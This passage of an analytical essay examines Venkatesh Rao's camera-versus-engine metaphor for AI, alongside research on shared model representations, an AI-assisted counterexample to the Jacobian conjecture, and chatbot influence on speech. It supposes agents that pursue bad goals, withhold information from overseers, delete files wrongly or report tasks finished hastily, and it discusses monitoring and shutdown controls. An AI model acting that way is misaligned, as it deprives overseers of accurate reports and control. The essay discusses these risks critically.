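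The translations scored up to 0.96 against the correct embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. For some pairs of models, the translator matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings without a mistake. It could not have done so if each model had arranged meanings in its own way. It was less reliable on hospital records, which differed from the encyclopedia-based text it had trained on, and picked the right record between 1% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models.

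Since all these models learned from human writing, the structure they share might come from language rather than from the world. Comparing language models with models trained on images is a better test, because photographs record the world without using words. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that both kinds of model become more alike as they grow and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

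Researchers still disagree about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argued that larger models get higher similarity scores partly because of how researchers calculate the scores. After a correction, models still agreed about which items are close neighbors, but much less about the distances between them, according to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction may have removed real agreement. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that 44 image and language models largely share the directions that lead from one item to another, even where they place the items differently.

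A model's design can also produce similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models with random parameters and 0.612 between trained ones. High scores are therefore poor evidence of a shared reality unless researchers also compare untrained models. The agreement about close neighbors gives the wide reading its best support here, though that support is modest.

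### Mathematics that was in no training text

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem open for decades. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

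The conjecture concerns functions that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a function stretches space at each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, one can reverse the function within any small enough region. The conjecture was that one can then reverse it everywhere. The counterexample is this function of three numbers:

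F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is always −2, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Nobody can reverse it there, because the output could have come from any of the three inputs.

The counterexample takes minutes to check but was much harder to find. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, counts 1,299 equations that must hold at once, against 120 adjustable coefficients in a general polynomial of that degree, and thinks brute force was very unlikely to succeed. Mathematicians worked out afterwards why the example exists. Tao's version multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the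 same output. Tao could verify the last step, which reduces the construction to three dimensions, but had no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

No training text contained this counterexample, which refutes the idea that models are limited to what people had already written. Rao could still answer that an instrument of discovery should be expected to find such things, since the counterexample, like a distant galaxy, was there before anyone looked. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI supplied no explanation with it, and astronomers also have to work out for themselves what a photograph shows.

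However, the comparison with a telescope fails in one respect, because light from the galaxy reaches the telescope, while the counterexample was not in the training text. Somebody had to work it out, like the product of two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Rao can count it as part of the data only by including everything that follows from the data. His ceiling would then be so high that it would do little to reassure anyone worried about what AI might work out next.

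### Changing the language it records

A language model can be a camera in Rao's sense and still be an engine in MacKenzie's, meaning a description that changes what it describes. ChatGPT uses some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", far more often than people did before its release, so researchers can trace its influence on how people speak.

Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, examined about 280,000 videos from academic YouTube channels. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some words typical of ChatGPT up to 51% more often than in the three years before. The researchers later extended the study to 740,249 hours of talks and podcasts and again found an abrupt rise. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) reduced this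 problem in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* by using 22.1 million words of unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts. They found a moderate rise in words associated with AI and no consistent change in synonyms not associated with AI.

The timing and the comparison with synonyms make it likely that chatbots caused part of the rise, though people may also have picked up the words from one another. The pattern resembles MacKenzie's account of option prices, because speech moved towards the model's version of English as people used the model. The effect is small so far, limited to a few dozen words among people who speak publicly about science and technology. But developers train new models on what people say and write, so later models will partly record the influence of earlier ones.

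## The 2026 sequel: AI agents as cameras or engines

In 2023, one of Rao's commenters objected that his camera metaphor left out the loop of acting and observing. Rao himself describes the same gap in *A Camera, Not an Engine II*, which he published on 20 June 2026, according to the copy of his feed in RSS Parrot's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident Analyses*. By then people were using LLMs as agents that wrote and ran programs for them. Rao writes that he had considered the first essay mostly complete, but that it lacked an account of agents, which at first sight look more like engines. He still thought his thesis was "getting truer by the day".

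### Information driving energy

Rao builds the new account on a definition he heard from Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the technology company Eigenlabs. Kannan defines intelligence as a unit of information driving a unit of energy, where "driving" means determining where the energy goes, not supplying it. For example, an astronomer works out where an object will be at a certain time, and this small amount of information directs the effort of turning the telescope. What the astronomer then sees can direct much more energy over many years. Rao first looked through a telescope in 1986, when his school astronomy club observed Halley's Comet, and he guesses that the experience still drives about 2 of the 100 watts his body uses.

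Rao suspects that a rigorous version of the definition will one day stand beside Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the least energy it takes to erase information:

E ≥ kT ln 2 for each bit erased

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, so the minimum at room temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Kannan's definition is far less precise. It gives no rate at which information should drive energy, and it leaves open whether a system is more intelligent when one bit directs a lot of energy or when many bits direct a little.

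Rao also leaves experience out of the definition. In 2022 he argued that talk of superhuman AI makes no sense unless there is something it is like to be the system. Now he calls a telescope that finds and tracks objects "a rudimentary sort of intelligence", without suggesting that it has a point of view. This brings him close to the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum who defined intelligence as whatever lets a search succeed in fewer tries. Rao doesn't comment on the change, though it removes one of his main reasons for dismissing his critics.

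### Pointing and programming

Rao says people do two things when they write prompts, one of which is pointing. He says the prompts he writes to produce an essay are more like coordinates for turning a telescope towards the right part of latent space than the thoughts he wants to think through. Much of his thinking before he writes a prompt is visual or just a gut feeling, and he needs only enough words to point the model in the right direction.

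The other is programming. A prompt may produce text that only another computer will read, or code that keeps running on a server long after its author has stopped paying attention. Rao compares such prompts to a judge's verdict, which changes someone's situation as soon as the judge speaks it. He finds this work more tiring than ordinary management because each word may set off a thousand more, and those may control computers and drones.

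Rao expects people to need fewer words over time. In an example set in 2032, someone asks an AI system for a fantasy story. The system shows them dragons, knights and magic potions while watching their face and perhaps their brain activity. It gradually works out what kind of story they want and whether it should be a book, a film or a game. He thinks a crude version is possible with existing technology.

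### Camera mode and engine mode

Besides sending out instructions, an agent compares what happened with what it expected, and the difference is its error signal. A thermostat set to 68°F in a room at 64°F has an error of four degrees, which turns on the heating. Rao adds that errors matter only when they exceed what he calls indifference. If the owner doesn't care about a degree either way, an error of half a degree is effectively zero. An agent whose errors are always this small needs no feedback, and Rao's example is the cheap toaster.

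Rao then asks whether an agent is a camera or an engine. He rejects the obvious answer, that it is both because it senses and acts. An agent is in camera mode when it gathers more information than it needs to control its own actions, and in engine mode when it releases more energy than it can control, leaving side effects for other people to deal with. He says that cameras reduce their errors "mindfully" and engines "brutally". He also links the modes to exploration and exploitation, the old distinction between trying something new to learn about it and using what one already knows.

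Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicates from its customer records. In engine mode, the agent merges every pair of records with the same name and address and reports that it has finished. In camera mode, it merges a few, notices that some belong to fathers and sons who share a name, and changes its rule. The company also learns something about its customers that it didn't ask for.

The distinction is useful in cases like this, but it is less sharp than Rao makes it sound. Seeing and doing aren't measured in the same unit, so it is often unclear which an agent does more of. An agent that tests each change carefully and makes ten thousand changes an hour does a lot of both. Rao also says that intelligence is the right balance for the situation, and that some situations call for very little feedback.

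The meaning of "camera" has also changed. In 2023 it described where a model's output comes from, which made every LLM a camera. In 2026 it describes how an agent behaves, and the same model can be a camera in one job and an engine in another. "A camera, not an engine" is therefore now partly advice. Rao ends the sequel by asking whether people will use "the most powerful camera ever built" to explore, or let it drive an epidemic of meltdowns that look like productivity gains.

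### Playable domains and runaway "productivity"

Rao thinks agents have looked like engines mainly because people have used them in highly playable domains. In such a domain, an agent's expectations are usually about right, and when they are wrong, the cause is a mistake rather than missing information. A chess player whose attack fails has seen every piece on the board but hasn't calculated far enough. Two people can even play chess by post on separate boards, and the boards will match as long as both players follow the moves. Rao thinks AI is revealing that a surprising amount of the universe is playable in this sense, though few real domains are as playable as chess.

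Programming only partly fits this description. What a program does follows from its code, as a chess position follows from the moves, but an agent that writes code usually also runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, so it gets plenty of feedback with little effort. The model that Sun and colleagues trained on robot puzzles also depended on a checker's verdicts to learn its solutions. Agents may therefore do well in playable domains because feedback is plentiful there, not because they can manage without it. By Rao's own test, a good coding agent would then often be in camera mode.

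He is more persuasive about what happens when feedback doesn't extend beyond the task. An agent in a playable domain can absorb huge amounts of its user's mental energy without doing visible damage, so the user gets no signal to stop. Rao uses this to explain one kind of "AI psychosis", in which people are carried away by what they and their agents are producing. Output grows exponentially, but the agents do no useful work, like an engine running with no load. He says many organizations are discovering that such "productivity" in isolated pockets does nothing for their profits and leaves them with explosive computing bills.

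Rao names none of these organizations and gives no figures, so others would need to confirm his observation. The mechanism is plausible, since a team that writes ten times as many internal tools gets no error signal from colleagues who never open them. But playable domains can still produce worthwhile results. Pure mathematics is about as playable as a domain can be, and it produced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem mathematicians had wanted answered for decades.

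### How much checking helps

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Rao's, shows why feedback matters so much to agents. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each, and a single error ruins the result. If nobody checks anything, the chance that every step is correct is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Now suppose that checks catch and correct nine errors in ten. The chance of a lasting error at each step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of a correct result rises to

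0.999^100 ≈ 0.90, or 90%.

With the same checks, the agent would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps, compared with about 1 in 23,000 without them.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the checks introduce no new ones. Real checks are often less reliable because an agent that has misunderstood a task may check its work against the same misunderstanding. Still, the example supports Rao's view that an agent with poor feedback will do badly at long tasks unless the domain is very forgiving.

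### Good feedback and bad goals

The same calculation leads to the main objection to Rao's account. If the 100 steps were part of a fraud, the checks would raise its chance of success from 37% to 90%, just as they would for an honest task. An error signal measures only how far an agent is from its goal, so it can't show that the goal is bad. Rao's storyteller of 2032 gets very rich feedback because it can read reactions its listener may not be aware of. If its goal were to sell the listener something they couldn't afford, that feedback would make it better at doing so.

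Rao's word "mindful" makes this problem easy to miss because it suggests someone considerate. A burglar who watches a house for a month before breaking in is mindful in Rao's sense, because he has seen far more than he has done.

People who consider AI uniquely dangerous worry mostly about this kind of competence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. It argues that such a system would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. Both claims are forecasts, and much of the dispute is about whether they are true. The narrower point about feedback, that camera mode makes an agent with a bad goal more dangerous, doesn't depend on either forecast.

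Rao does worry about harm. He writes that agents in engine mode cause unintended consequences "that you may be indifferent to, but others might not be", and that these people may eventually respond with hostility. This covers an agent that deletes files it wrongly classed as unneeded, one that floods a public service with automated requests, and also large accidents, as he warns of "runaway meltdown conditions" where feedback is missing. He also says that engines are to some degree necessarily stupid, malicious or indifferent to consequences.

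Rao's account omits harm that somebody intends and goals that an agent picks up in training without anyone choosing them. He writes "you" for whoever is in the loop, and hardly separates the user's expectations from the agent's. If the user and the agent always had the same goals, better feedback would solve most of the problem, but alignment is a problem because their goals might differ.

Rao could answer that an agent in camera mode produces a surplus of information, which might help people notice a bad goal. This would help only if the information reached them, and an agent with a bad goal would have a reason to withhold some of it.

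### Why instruments become agents

One way to avoid the danger would be to limit AI to giving people information and leave every action to them. The essayist Gwern Branwen calls such a system a tool AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, he argues against relying on this approach and gives two reasons why agents will replace tool AIs.

The first is economic. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, and in a business such as high-speed trading the opportunity will be gone by then. Companies that let the system act will therefore beat those that don't. The second is that agents become better at the tool's own job. A system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think about a question will learn more than one that takes whatever people give it. In Rao's terms, a telescope that can turn itself towards a sudden flash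 will record events that would be over before an astronomer could give it instructions.

The second reason is a problem for the camera metaphor because even people who only want to see better have a motive to build agents. Rao describes the same development from the user's side in his account of prompting. He began by pointing a model at things, and by 2026 some of his prompts were becoming programs that ran on their own. Branwen's argument shows that calling AI an instrument won't stop people from turning it into an agent, but it doesn't show that these agents will have bad goals.

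### Social technology and normal technology

Two groups of academics also decline to treat AI mainly as an autonomous agent, for reasons different from Rao's. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025) that large models are a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for instance, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number.

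Farrell has continued to defend this view. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026), an interview, presents markets, bureaucracies and AI as a kind of "lossy JPG" of complex societies. A lossy JPG is a compressed image that leaves out some of the original detail, so this comparison, like Rao's, treats a model as a sort of picture. Farrell's picture is of society, whereas Rao hopes to see the universe remembering its own past. Farrell is also more interested in who controls the system. He and the political scientist Abraham Newman have studied how governments turn centralized networks into weapons, as the United States has done with SWIFT, the system banks use to message each other. An AI that millions of people depend on could give its owner similar power, and Rao's distinction between camera and engine doesn't address that danger.

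Farrell and his co-authors said in 2025 that future systems might be more like intelligent agents, but that large models were not. This was easier to maintain before companies put the same models inside agents. But the comparison with institutions can be extended to agents. A bureaucracy can refuse someone a visa without being a person or having experiences. It can also pursue a badly chosen target for years, even if its officials are very well informed.

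The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are closer to Rao's 2022 position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as important but normal, like electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to take decades because organizations change slowly. Like Rao, they deny that more intelligence automatically brings more power over the world, and they treat deception by an AI system as an engineering problem.

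Narayanan and Kapoor say much more than Rao about how to control agents. Companies can restrict an agent's permissions, monitor it, and build in ways to stop it if something goes wrong. They can also give it minor tasks before important ones, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that badly misinterprets its instructions to fail at that stage. They answer arguments like Branwen's by saying that poorly controlled agents will make too many errors to be worth using. The 37% success rate in the example above gives this some support, since few companies would pay for an agent that usually fails. But this gives companies a reason to want agents that are reliable at their tasks, and an agent that behaves well on minor tasks may behave differently on others.

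### Rao's posts of autumn 2026

Since 2022, Rao has changed his opinion of the people who fear AI more than his opinion of the danger. The "meltdown" he warns of in the sequel is the kind of reactor accident he had already classed as a normal engineering risk. But that autumn he began to treat the AI safety movement as a problem in itself.

In *EA Safety* (2026), Rao describes what he calls the "EA formation". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through careful reasoning, but Rao's label also covers rationalism, research on existential risk, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He has known many of the formation's members for nearly 20 years, and some wrote for Ribbonfarm. He used to think that he and they could safely ignore each other, but he now considers the formation too powerful for that and wants others to keep its influence in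 check.

His main criticism is that its members are bad at doubting a model, though good at expressing uncertainty within it. Someone may carefully lower an estimate from 80% to 60% without asking whether the framework behind it leaves out something that people from another discipline or moral tradition would notice. This is a reasonable warning about any precise probability of human extinction. It applies equally to Rao's own comparison of hostile AI to ghosts, which depended on a framework that required machines to have experience. The movement may also be right about the risk even if it has too much influence.

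Rao (2026), in *Cognitive Mercantilism*, compares panic about AI to economic beliefs from before capitalism. He draws on the historian Joyce Appleby, who describes mercantilists as believing that wealth was finite, that elites needed to control ordinary people firmly, that only supply mattered, and that most people were fit only for farm work. Rao finds the same beliefs today, with "intelligence" in place of "wealth". Farming once occupied about 80% of the population. Machines and better methods reduced that to a small minority, but the people no longer needed on farms did not become useless. Rao is bad at growing plants himself, yet he eats better than any peasant did. He suggests that most people could likewise consume a lot of intelligence while producing little of it.

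The comparison addresses fears about work, status and who may be trusted with AI. Even for those fears it is incomplete, because people who left farming bought their food by selling other kinds of work, much of it mental, and Rao's consumers of intelligence would need something else to sell. It has little bearing on the fear of agents with bad goals, since grain has no goals.

Rao published "The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing" on 13 September 2026, four days before he criticized the EA formation. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, defines pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, and contrasts it with a pause. People can support pacing because they fear losing control of AI, or because they want to give slow-moving institutions time to adapt. A case for pacing is therefore compatible with Rao's 2022 position that AI is dangerous in the way other powerful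 technologies are.
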